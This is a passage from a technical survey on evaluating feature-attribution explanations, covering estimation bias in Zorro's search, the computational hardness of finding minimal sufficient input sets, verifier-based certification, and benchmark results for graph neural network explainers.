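A search that keeps the set with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose score was overestimated by chance. Suppose 20 candidate sets all have a true agreement score of 0.90, and a search with τ = 0.98 tests each on 10 samples. A set passes only if all 10 predictions agree, which happens with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is over 99.9%, and the search would report a score of 1 for a set whose true score is 0.90. With 100 samples per set, at least 99 predictions have to agree, and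 the chance that any of the 20 passes falls to 0.6%.

Drawing new samples for the stopping test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if the search repeats the test after each addition. A set with a true score of 0.90 that is tested five times with 10 new samples each has an 88% chance of passing at least once.

Funke and colleagues ran Zorro on Cora with a GCN and varied the number of samples used in the search. They then evaluated the finished explanations again with 100 random samples. The feature counts below are typical values calculated from the average entropies they report.

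| Samples per score | Score when measured again, τ = 0.85 | Features, τ = 0.85 | Score when measured again, τ = 0.98 | Features, τ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 81 | 0.88 | 151 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 9 | 0.96 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 7 | 0.97 | 15 |
| 150 | 0.87 | 7 | 0.97 | 13 |

With 10 samples and τ = 0.98, the search stopped at explanations that scored 0.88 on average and had ten times as many features as those found with 100 samples. This is probably because an estimate from 10 samples can take only 11 different values, so many candidates tie and the search chooses among them almost arbitrarily. It then adds features that do little, and each addition gives the estimate another chance to reach τ by luck.

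These results contradict a theorem in the same paper, which states that Zorro's explanations have an RDT-Fidelity of at least τ. The proof is that the loop continues until the score passes τ, and that selecting everything gives a score of 1. But the loop uses an estimate of the score, so the proof shows only that the estimate passes τ. In the main experiments, which used 100 samples, the average RDT-Fidelity for τ = 0.98 was 0.96 or 0.97 in all 12 combinations of architecture and dataset. For τ = 0.85 it was between 0.86 and 0.88. The last element added often carries the score well past 0.85, which makes up for some of the error, but the score can't go far past 0.98. Even at τ = 0.85, an average above the threshold doesn't guarantee that each explanation is above it.

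Rate-Distortion Explanation can have a related problem, although it computes distortion without sampling. Its formula is approximate, so an optimiser may favour weights whose distortion the formula underestimates. Macdonald and colleagues at least evaluate the finished rankings on random fillings that the optimiser didn't use.

### Fresh samples and confidence bounds

The simplest remedy is to measure the final set's fidelity again with samples that were not used to choose it. The new estimate has an average error of zero, though its errors are still skewed when fidelity is near 1. Mazur and colleagues describe the same remedy in reinforcement learning, where an agent estimates the value of each possible action and picks the highest. Using the same estimator to pick the action and to estimate its value makes the values too high, and using a second estimator for the chosen action counteracts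 this.

Estimating fidelity again on fresh samples gives an unbiased score but doesn't ensure that the set meets the threshold τ. To be confident that it does, the search should stop only when a lower confidence bound on fidelity passes τ. Zorro's default of 100 samples is too few for this at τ = 0.98. Even if every sample agrees, the 95% lower bound passes 0.98 only with at least 149 samples.

The bound also has to allow for the number of tests. If a search makes at most M tests with new samples each time, dividing the permitted error probability α by M keeps the chance of any false pass below α. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples per test for a margin of h is

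N ≥ ln(M/α)/(2h²).

For h = 0.05 and α = 0.05, a single test requires 600 samples, and running 1,000 tests requires 1,981 samples per test. The correction for multiple tests is manageable because the number of samples per test, N, grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, M.

Anchors already requires the lower bound to pass τ. On three tabular datasets with three models each, Ribeiro and colleagues found average precision on unseen data between 93.4% and 99.7%, with two of the nine averages below the 95% target. The guarantee applies to the distribution D, which they built from the validation data, so small shortfalls on other data don't violate it.

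Anchors did less well in other tests. The precision of a rule for a decision tree can be calculated exactly, and *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports that Anchors with its default threshold failed to produce rules that were both precise and short. On one dataset, less than 20% of an explanation overlapped with the inputs on the relevant path through the tree. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) applied a stricter test to models made of many small trees by searching for any filling that changes the prediction. Such a filling existed for 3.0% of the Anchors explanations on a lending dataset, for 80.5% on census data, and for over 99% on two other datasets. An explanation can fail this test and still have a precision of 95%, which permits exceptions in one case out of 20.

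### Newer searches and networks that select their own inputs

Recent methods try to make the search more efficient or more thorough. *MAnchors* (2025) stores the rules that Anchors has found for earlier inputs and adapts them to new inputs. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) draws a sample of altered inputs and uses a constraint solver to find the best rule of a given size for that sample. The error in precision was below 20% on 20 of 25 benchmarks and below 10% on nine of them. An exact solver avoids the bad early choices of a greedy search, but it can still pick a rule that fits the sample better than the distribution it was drawn from.

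*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) searches graphs with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of choices and spends more time on the promising ones. Each step adds a node to a connected subgraph, up to a limit on the number of edges. The user sets how much weight to give to fidelity, to familiar patterns such as chemical groups, and to stability when the graph changes slightly. For stability, the method must also search several altered copies of the graph.

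Fidelity here is the harmonic mean of a deletion test for sufficiency and one for necessity, so it is low if either score is low. A subgraph that preserves the model's full confidence scores only about 0.2 if removing it changes the confidence by 0.1. The search therefore tends to reject a sufficient subgraph when the rest of the graph supports the same prediction. The search is random, so its results vary from run to run, and Verma and colleagues measure this variation with several random seeds before they interpret small differences.

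An amortised method pays for the search once, during training, and then explains each new input almost for free. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train a network with two outputs, a prediction and a weight between 0 and 1 for each input. The inputs whose weights reach a cut-off form the selected set. Each training step runs the network twice, first on the original input and then on a copy in which the unselected inputs have other values. The training loss is

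L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card.

L_pred penalises wrong predictions, L_faith penalises a different prediction on the altered copy, and L_card, the sum of the weights, keeps the set small. The factors λ and ξ balance the three terms. The unselected inputs can take fixed values, random values, or values that an adversarial attack picks to change the prediction. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) defines sufficiency by a threshold on the agreement score.

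Like training on masked inputs, this approach reduces the off-distribution problem but can't explain a model someone else has already trained. L_faith can also fall either because the network selects better inputs or because it becomes less sensitive to the inputs it leaves out. The cut-off applies to the weights and doesn't guarantee a particular agreement score, so an evaluator still has to measure the score by sampling. One round of samples per explanation is enough, since the network selected the set without using those samples.

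## Exact guarantees and the cost of finding the smallest set

The searches described so far aim for high average agreement. Researchers who work with formal logic use a stricter standard, called a sufficient reason, which requires the prediction to stay the same under every completion, meaning every way of filling in the unselected inputs. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) call a subset-minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation, and other authors call it a prime implicant.

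For discrete inputs, this standard is the case δ = 1, provided that every completion has a positive probability, because a single exception then lowers the agreement score below 1. Without these conditions, a score of 1 does not rule out exceptions. If an unselected input is a real number and the prediction changes only when it is exactly 0.5, a random draw will almost surely miss the exception. Conditional draws can also miss exceptions, as in the copied-feature example, where {x2} scores 1 only because the input that would change the prediction never occurs in the data.

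Izza and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small decision tree. Its inputs x1 and x2 take values from 1 to 4, and x3 is 1 or 2. The tree returns "no" if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if neither is 1 and x3 is 1. Otherwise it returns "yes", including for the input (4,4,2). Fixing x1 and x3 at their values in this input guarantees a "yes". Fixing x3 alone leaves 16 completions, and only the one with x1 = x2 = 1 gives "no", so {x3} scores 15/16, or about 0.94. Lowering δ from 1 to 0.93 therefore shortens the explanation from two inputs to one.

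### What a score of 0.98 leaves open

Suppose 20 bits are unselected and each is a fair coin flip. There are 1,048,576 completions. With a score of 0.98, up to 20,971 of them can change the prediction, and the score doesn't show which ones.

The exceptions may have a common cause. Suppose a bank's model approves an application, and an explanation with a score of 0.98 lists the applicant's income and savings. If the model rejects the 2% of applicants who have a recent bankruptcy, the explanation could be wrong for exactly those applicants. One of them who had the same income and savings and relied on the explanation would expect a loan and be rejected.

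Average agreement is enough for someone who wants to know which inputs usually keep the prediction the same, as long as the replacement values resemble the cases they care about. Exceptions matter more when an attacker can choose the other inputs, when a single failure could have severe consequences, or when the model will later receive inputs from a different distribution.

Izza and colleagues argue that an explanation offers no insight into why a bank declined a loan if it is also consistent with an approval. This seems too strong, because a set of inputs that leads to rejection 98% of the time is still informative. They accept some exceptions themselves to keep explanations short.

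### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding a solution might take far longer. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different. PP contains problems about majorities, such as whether more than half of all possible inputs make a logical formula true.

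NP^PP combines NP and PP. To solve a problem in this class, one guesses a solution and then checks it with an imaginary device that answers any majority question in one step. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-sufficient set of at most k inputs exists is NP^PP-complete for any ½ ≤ δ < 1. This means the problem is in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The NP part comes from the number of possible sets, and the PP part comes from counting, for each set, the completions that preserve the prediction.

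The proof applies to Boolean functions written as logical formulas, where the unselected bits are set by fair coin flips. Neural networks can represent such functions, so the hardness result also applies to them. Checking a set is easier when δ = 1, because a single exception rules it out and so no counting is needed.

The proof starts from E-MAJ-SAT, a standard NP^PP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether the first k variables of a given formula can be set so that more than half of the settings of the remaining variables make the formula true. Wäldchen and colleagues show how to turn any instance of this problem into a question about δ-sufficient sets, so a fast algorithm for finding small explanations would also solve E-MAJ-SAT.

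The main obstacle is that E-MAJ-SAT lets one choose the values of variables, while an explainer can only choose which existing values to hold fixed. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give each of the k variables two copies. In the input to be explained, the first copy is 0 and the second is 1, so fixing the first copy amounts to setting the variable to 0, and fixing the second to setting it to 1.

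The free copy may still disagree with the fixed one. Whenever any pair disagrees, the new function uses a fair coin to decide whether to flip its output, so exactly half of these cases come out true. Let b be the probability that all pairs agree, and g the probability that the formula is true when they do. The overall probability of a true output is

½ + b(g − ½),

which is above ½ exactly when g is. For two variables with one copy of each fixed, b is ¼, so g = ¾ gives 9/16. The rest of the construction moves the threshold from ½ to δ and ensures that selecting anything other than one copy from each pair brings no advantage.

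### Why approximation doesn't help

In practice, the difference between a score of 0.9500 and one of 0.9499 doesn't matter. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore consider an easier problem, in which an algorithm only has to distinguish sets that score at least δ from sets that score below δ − γ. Random sampling can do this for any single set, as the earlier bounds on sample size show. This avoids exact counting, but there are still too many sets to test.

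Wäldchen and colleagues prove that allowing a set somewhat larger than the smallest doesn't help either. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of inputs and α is any number between 0 and 1. With 10,000 inputs and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000, which would be little more useful than the factor of 10,000 guaranteed by returning all the inputs.

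The proof uses a function that returns 1 if a given formula is true or if every bit in a long list of extra bits is 1. The input being explained is all ones. If some setting makes the formula true, fixing a small set of bits can almost guarantee that setting. If no setting does, only the extra bits can keep the output at 1, and the set must include nearly all of them. An algorithm that distinguished these cases would solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

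These results concern the worst case. Unless P = NP, they rule out a fast method that guarantees a nearly smallest set for every model. However, Wäldchen and colleagues point out that people regularly solve NP-hard optimisation problems in practice, and a trained network may be much easier to explain than a function designed for a proof.

### Adding an input can lower the score

The search is harder for δ below 1 partly because fixing another input can lower the agreement score. Take the function

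f = (NOT x1) OR x2

at the input (1,1), with fair coin flips for unselected bits. The function returns 1 in three of the four possible cases, so the empty set scores 3/4. Fixing x1 at 1 leaves only x2 to decide the output, and the score falls to 1/2. Fixing x2 at 1 instead gives a score of 1. The value x1 = 1 works against the prediction, and fixing it removes the cases with x1 = 0, in which f always returns 1.

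Fixing another input can't make a sufficient reason insufficient, because it only removes completions, and all of them already preserve the prediction. Simple pruning therefore works for δ = 1. It starts with all inputs fixed, tries to drop each one once, and drops it if the remaining set is still sufficient. An input that it can't drop at one point can't be dropped later, when fewer inputs are fixed, so one pass produces a subset-minimal set.

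For lower thresholds, one pass can leave in an input that could be removed. With δ = 3/4 in the example above, suppose the pass tries removing x2 first. It keeps x2, because {x1} scores only 1/2, and then drops x1. The result is {x2}, even though the empty set also reaches 3/4.

Izza and colleagues call a set locally minimal if dropping any one of its inputs lowers the score below δ. They present a single pass as a way to find such a set, but in the example the pass returns {x2}, which is not locally minimal. Repeating the pass until the set stops changing fixes this.

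Even a locally minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose a model takes two groups of six bits and returns 1 if both groups are all ones or if neither is. The input to be explained has 12 ones. If one bit is free, its group is all ones only half the time, so the score falls from 1 to ½. With δ = 0.95, pruning can't drop any bit and returns all 12. But if every bit is free, both groups almost always contain a zero, and the score is (63/64)² + (1/64)² ≈ 0.97, so the empty set also meets the threshold.

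A decision tree with 49 leaves can represent this model. For a decision tree, the score of any one set is easy to compute exactly. The number of completions that reach a leaf is the product of the number of values each input can take on the path to it. In Izza and colleagues' tree, with x3 fixed at 2, the "yes" leaves receive 3, 3 and 9 completions and the "no" leaves receive 1 and 0, so the score is 15/16. Finding a subset-minimal δ-sufficient set is still NP-hard for decision trees, even with independent and uniformly distributed inputs, according to a 2022 proof by Arenas and colleagues that Bassan and colleagues cite in *Unifying Formal Explanations*.

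The known results for explaining a single prediction are:

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal set, δ = 1 | polynomial time | one NP-hard check per input |
| Smallest set, δ = 1 | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Subset-minimal set, δ below 1 | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Smallest set, δ below 1 | NP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

Σ₂ᵖ is a class above NP in which one guesses a solution and then has to rule out every exception to it.

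Pruning works better in practice than these results suggest. Izza and colleagues tested it on decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and a family of models based on graphs of tests, and the sets it found were usually subset-minimal. For decision trees, they also used a general-purpose logic solver to find the smallest set. Each input gets a variable that records whether it is fixed, and the constraints count how many completions reach each leaf. The number of solver calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, although each call may take a long time.

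### One set for every input

Bassan and colleagues show that the score behaves much better when it is averaged over all inputs. Their global score uses the same selected set S for every input:

v(S) = E[Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S)],

where the average is over inputs x from the data distribution, and z is another input from the same distribution. The earlier function f = (NOT x1) OR x2 gives these scores:

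| Selected set | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| {x1} | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| {x2} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| {x1, x2} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fixing x1 lowers the score for (1,1) but raises it for the other three inputs, so the average rises. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global score is monotone, which means that adding an input never lowers it. For a model with two classes and a binary input t that isn't yet selected, the gain from adding t is the average of

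2P₁P₀(g₁ − g₀)²

over the values of the inputs already selected. Here P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities that t is 1 or 0, and g₁ and g₀ are the probabilities that the model then predicts class 1. A square can't be negative, so neither can the gain. When x1 is the first input added, P₁ and P₀ are ½, g₁ is ½ and g₀ is 1. The gain is 1/8, which matches the table.

Monotonicity holds for any data distribution. If the inputs are statistically independent, the global score is also supermodular, meaning an input adds at least as much to a set as to any of its subsets. In the table, x2 adds 1/8 to the empty set and 1/4 to {x1}.

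Correlated inputs can break this second property. Bassan and colleagues give an example in which the model returns x1, which is correlated with x2. Adding x2 to the empty set raises the score by 0.08, because x2 helps predict x1, but adding it to {x1} doesn't change the score.

Monotonicity is enough to make pruning reliable. Bassan and colleagues show that pruning finds a subset-minimal global set for decision trees in polynomial time if the global score can be computed in polynomial time, as it can when the inputs are independent. The same holds for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, if the data distribution is a finite dataset, because one can compute the score by comparing all pairs of items. But explaining one prediction of a neural network is NP-hard even with a finite dataset.

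Finding the smallest global set is harder. If the inputs are also independent, a search that adds one input at a time finds a set whose size is within a guaranteed factor of the smallest. This factor depends on the dataset and on how much an input's gain changes as other inputs are added. Inputs in real datasets are rarely independent, so this guarantee has limited practical use. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a single prediction, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

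There can also be more than one subset-minimal global set. Suppose a model returns the majority vote of 21 fair bits. All sets of 11 bits have the same global score, and all sets of 10 bits score lower. If δ lies between these two scores, there are 352,716 subset-minimal sets, and the one that pruning returns depends on the order in which it removes bits.

The global score identifies inputs that matter across the whole dataset, but these may have had little to do with a particular loan applicant's rejection. The theorem also doesn't cover the average scores that Funke and colleagues report for their explainers, because those explainers select a different set for each node.

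### Certifying a set with a verifier

For neural networks, a verifier can prove that a set of inputs is sufficient. A verifier is a program that checks whether any point in a given region can produce a given kind of output. Here the region contains every point where the selected inputs keep their original values and the others stay within a distance ε of theirs. If the verifier proves that no point in this region changes the class, the set is certified.

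Many verifiers track ranges of values through the network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give a small example with the input (0,1,1), in which the second and third values are fixed and the first may vary from 0 to 1. One neuron computes 2x1 + 2x2 + x3, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying the ranges through to the output gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, so the network predicts class 2 for every allowed value of the first input.

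Even if the ranges overlap, the set may be sufficient, because the ranges can include combinations of values that never occur together. Exact verifiers avoid this uncertainty, but the problem they solve is NP-complete for standard networks. Pruning also needs one check per input, or 784 checks for a 28 × 28 image.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation by first running the checks on a smaller network. The method merges neurons that behave similarly and widens the output ranges to cover the resulting error. Any set sufficient for the smaller network is then also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, the method looks for a counterexample and tests it on the original network. If the counterexample works there too, the input must stay in the explanation. If it works only on the smaller network, the method splits some merged neurons and tries again.

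The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The sizes below are the average number of inputs selected when the search reached its time limit of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 seconds respectively. The run times come from a separate comparison without these limits.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, original network only | 409 | 449 | 502 |
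| Size, with merged neurons | 204 | 308 | 231 |
| Run time, original network only | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Run time, with merged neurons | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Anchors explanations that are sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| Sufficient input subsets that pass | 22% | 0% | 6% |

Merging neurons cut the run time by 36% to 56%, but explaining a traffic sign image still took almost three hours. Anchors took about a second or less per image. The certified explanations were also large, averaging 204 pixels for MNIST, or about a quarter of the image.

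The last two rows show how often explanations from Anchors and from Carter and colleagues' search pass the verifier's worst-case test, which neither method was designed for. Neural networks are often vulnerable to small, coordinated changes in many pixels. Random sampling is very unlikely to produce these changes, so a set can have an agreement score near 1 and still fail certification.

A certified set can also have a low agreement score, because the verifier considers only values within ε of the original ones, while the score may use replacements from outside that range. If ε is small enough, even the empty set may pass, which shows only that the network is stable near this input. Replacing the unselected pixels with those of another image could still change the prediction.

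### Networks that make the search easy

Some network designs make it possible to find the smallest certified set quickly. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study networks that process each input separately and add up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each fᵢ is a small neural network with a single input, and β₀ is a constant. With two classes, the model predicts class 1 if the total is at least 0.

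Because the inputs don't interact, the worst case for each one can be found separately. If the model predicts class 1, a verifier estimates how far each fᵢ can fall when its input varies within the allowed region. These estimates only need to be precise enough to rank the inputs. The smallest sufficient set consists of the inputs with the largest possible falls, and a binary search finds how many of them to fix.

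Suppose the total is 4.5 and the four inputs can lower it by 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the last two are free, the total can fall by 3 and stays positive, so fixing the first two is sufficient. No smaller set is sufficient, because freeing any three inputs would let the total fall by at least 6. Simple pruning could return a set of three. If it frees the first input, the total can fall to 0.5, and the other three must stay fixed.

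After the ranking, the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so 1,000 inputs require about 10 checks instead of 1,000. In the 2026 experiments, the method found smaller explanations than earlier algorithms in much less time, although the earlier ones aimed only for subset-minimal sets.

This shortcut applies to the strict standard but not to average agreement. For example, the function (NOT x1) OR x2 is an additive model, since it returns 1 exactly when 0.5 − x1 + x2 is at least 0, but its agreement score at (1,1) falls from 3/4 to 1/2 when x1 is fixed.

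## What explainers score in experiments

Funke and colleagues compared explainers in the 2021 paper that introduced RDT-Fidelity. They used three citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed) and trained four types of two-layer GNN on each: a GCN, a graph attention network (GAT), a GIN, and APPNP, which predicts from each node's own features and then spreads the predictions along the edges. They explained the predictions for 300 randomly chosen nodes per dataset and scored each explanation with 100 random fillings of the other inputs.

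The explainers produce different kinds of output. GNNExplainer learns soft weights for edges and features. PGExplainer trains a second network to weight the edges. PGM-Explainer perturbs the input many times, fits a simple probabilistic model to the GNN's responses and returns a hard set of nodes. The gradient method weights each input by how much a small change in it would change the GNN's output.

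| Explainer | Cora, GCN | Lowest of 12 combinations | Highest of 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro, τ = 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| PGExplainer | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gradients | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Empty set | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Zorro scores highest largely because it adds nodes and features until its own estimate of RDT-Fidelity passes 0.98, while the other explainers optimise something else. Its score of 0.97 therefore shows mainly that its search works.

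The size of Zorro's explanations is more informative. PGM-Explainer selects no features, so the test holds every word fixed on the nodes it selects. On Cora with a GCN, that is typically 8 nodes with 1,433 words each, or about 11,000 matrix entries. Zorro gets a higher score by fixing about 75. Funke and colleagues also ran Zorro with lower thresholds, and the typical sizes below follow from the average entropies they report:

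| Agreement score | Nodes | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.83 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.91 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.97 | 5 | 15 |

Three words on two nodes score higher than PGExplainer's whole explanation. Going from 0.91 to 0.97 nearly doubles the number of words.

Explanations this small aren't always available. In a denser graph of Amazon products, Zorro also scored 0.98 with a GCN, but it typically needed about 120 nodes and 300 of the 767 words. An explanation with 120 nodes may be accurate, but few people could use it. PGM-Explainer still returned about 9 nodes, but its score fell to 0.24, and GNNExplainer scored 0.43.

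### Tests that Zorro doesn't optimise

Funke and colleagues also ran a version of the remove-and-retrain test. They explained every training node in Cora, added up the feature masks, and kept the words that an explainer had selected most often. They then trained a new GCN on those words alone. With Zorro's top ten words, the new network's accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.79 with all 1,433 words. With the top 100, accuracy fell by less than 0.01. GNNExplainer's words did worse than the gradient method's, which reverses their order in the first table.

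This result doesn't depend on RDT-Fidelity. But like other retraining tests, it shows how informative the words are for the task, and the original network may have relied on other words.

The other test uses artificial graphs with house-shaped subgraphs added to them. Each node's class depends on its position and on which of two communities it belongs to. Precision is the share of the nodes the explainer selects that are in the same house as the node being explained.

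| Explainer | Precision | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Zorro, τ = 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Gradients | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| SubgraphX | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| PGExplainer | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Empty set | 0 | 0.55 |

SubgraphX, which searches for connected subgraphs, appears only here because it took over an hour per node.

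Zorro has the highest precision, but the comparison favours it because a smaller set of nodes is less likely to include a wrong one. Zorro typically returned two or three nodes, while Funke and colleagues converted the soft masks into sets of about five, the size of a house. An explainer that returned only the node being explained would have a precision of 1, since that node is always in its own house.

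Precision is also weak evidence about the trained model, because an explainer can evidently find the house even when the model hasn't learned to recognise it. Funke and colleagues repeated the test on a network with random weights, which classified none of the house nodes correctly, and the gradient method still had a precision of 0.94. After 200 rounds of training, the network still got every house node wrong, but Zorro's precision at τ = 0.98 was already 0.90.

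Another problem with the agreement scores in this table is that the empty set scores 0.55 even though there are eight classes. This is probably because resampling leaves the edges in place, so the network can still determine a node's position from the graph and has to guess only between two communities.

### BAGEL

In BAGEL, Rathee and colleagues extended the comparison to more explainers and to whole graphs. For the citation networks, their scores for Zorro, PGM-Explainer, GNNExplainer and the two gradient methods are identical to those in the Zorro paper, which has the same four authors, so they aren't an independent replication. The new explainers include SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients, which sums them along a path from a blank input to the real one. On Cora with a GCN, they scored 0.44 and 0.45, about three times the score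 of plain gradients.

For whole graphs, Rathee and colleagues explained predictions for 50 molecules from MUTAG and 50 proteins from PROTEINS, where the task is to tell enzymes from other proteins. They left out Zorro because it explains only predictions for single nodes.

| Dataset and model | PGM-Explainer | GNNExplainer | Six gradient-based explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.38–0.39 |
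| MUTAG, GAT | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85–0.87 |
| MUTAG, GIN | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.58–0.59 |
| MUTAG, APPNP | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96–0.97 |
| PROTEINS, GCN | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| PROTEINS, GAT | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.90–0.92 |
| PROTEINS, GIN | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.89–0.90 |
| PROTEINS, APPNP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94–0.95 |

Rathee and colleagues conclude that most methods perform relatively well here. I doubt the table supports this, because it has no row for the empty set. Both tasks have two classes, and APPNP classified 58% of the proteins correctly. If it gave nearly every protein the same label, any explanation would score close to 1. The six gradient-based explainers also differ by at most 0.02 in every row, although Integrated Gradients and plain gradients were 0.30 apart on Cora. I would expect this if the scores mostly reflected the model and hardly depended on the explanation.

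For molecules, deletion tests can't easily replace resampling. *Evaluating GNN Explainer Faithfulness in Molecular Property Prediction Using Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency* (Pajari, 2024) applied BAGEL's deletion measures to a network that detects benzene rings. Cutting a molecule into an explanation and a remainder often produced chemically invalid fragments, which the network couldn't process. The paper recommends measures that leave the molecule whole, and resampling the features does this.

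The explainers rank differently in some other BAGEL tests. One uses film reviews converted to graphs, with words as nodes and edges between nearby words. Each word's features are 300 numbers with no readable meaning, so Rathee and colleagues kept the features and deleted nodes. They averaged the loss of confidence over explanations containing between 1% and 50% of the nodes. For a GCN, the loss was 0.56 with GNNExplainer and only 0.02 with plain gradients. Rathee and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer does worse because it learns its node and feature masks together, while this test uses only the node mask.

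Another test plants a cause that the explainer should find. Rathee and colleagues took nodes that a model had misclassified, connected each to ten training nodes with its correct label, and retrained the model. On Cora, this corrected 79 of the 88 nodes that a GCN had misclassified. A good explanation of a corrected prediction should include the ten added neighbours. GNNExplainer's top 20 nodes included 8.4 of them on average. Zorro found 8, but it selected 45 nodes. The planted edges are better evidence than planted houses because the prediction changed after they were added, although retraining could also have changed it in other ways.

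### How the mask rule changes the score

The gradient method scored only 0.15 on Cora, but its ranking of the inputs may still be useful. In the main experiment, Funke and colleagues kept the fractional weights in soft masks, so the test blended each original value with a random one. If most weights are near 0, the input is almost entirely random, and the score is close to that of the empty set.

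The appendix to the Zorro paper converts the soft masks to hard ones by three rules. Two keep the top 30% or the top half of the entries in each mask, so the top-half rule keeps half the nodes and half the words. The other rescales the weights to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps everything above 0.01. The scores for Cora with a GCN are:

| Mask rule | GNNExplainer | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Soft weights | 0.71 | 0.15 |
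| Top 30% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Top half | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Everything above 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The gradient method goes from trailing GNNExplainer by 0.56 to leading it slightly, though the model and the explanations are unchanged. GNNExplainer scores 0.98, above Zorro's 0.97, but the last rule keeps nearly all 1,433 words on about 14 nodes for GNNExplainer.

The top-half rule keeps 716 words, almost 50 times as many as Zorro selects. Funke and colleagues didn't test a random half, so it's unclear how much of the 0.89 comes from the gradients and how much from the size of the set. The last rule gives some evidence for the gradients, because it still scores 0.89 with only about 98 of their words, on about 17 nodes.

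The mask rule also affects other tests. In BAGEL's test with added neighbours, 42% of GNNExplainer's top 20 nodes were correct. When Rathee and colleagues instead kept every node with an above-average weight, the explanation grew to 108 nodes, and 11% of them were correct.

Evaluators can also tune the cut-off. Proszewska and Siddharth try nine cut-offs in each experiment and keep the one that best matches the known explanation or, if none is known, the one with the highest sum of sufficiency and necessity. This shows every explainer at its best, but a user who has to choose a cut-off in advance may get a lower score.

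### Correcting for the empty set

To compare scores across datasets, one can correct them for the empty set's score, p₀. A simple correction is

(p − p₀)/(1 − p₀),

which is 0 for an explanation no better than selecting nothing and 1 for a perfect one. Statisticians use the same form in Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the agreement between two raters for the agreement expected by chance. Funke and colleagues don't apply this correction, but their averages for a GCN are enough to calculate it:

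| Explainer | Cora, raw | Cora, corrected | PubMed, raw | PubMed, corrected | Houses, raw | Houses, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro, τ = 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| PGExplainer | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.07 |

Before the correction, PGExplainer scores about the same on Cora and PubMed, and highest on the houses. After the correction, its score on PubMed is half its score on Cora, and on the houses it is barely better than selecting nothing. The correction can't change the order of the explainers within a dataset, because each dataset has a single p₀.

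Correcting an average can mislead when p₀, the empty set's score, varies between predictions. Suppose two explanations both score 0.9, and the empty set scores 0.1 for one prediction and 0.9 for the other. The corrected scores are 0.89 and 0, which average 0.44. Correcting the averages instead gives (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Correcting each prediction separately is better, but if p₀ is close to 1, small sampling errors produce large swings in the corrected score, so the plain difference p − p₀ is safer.

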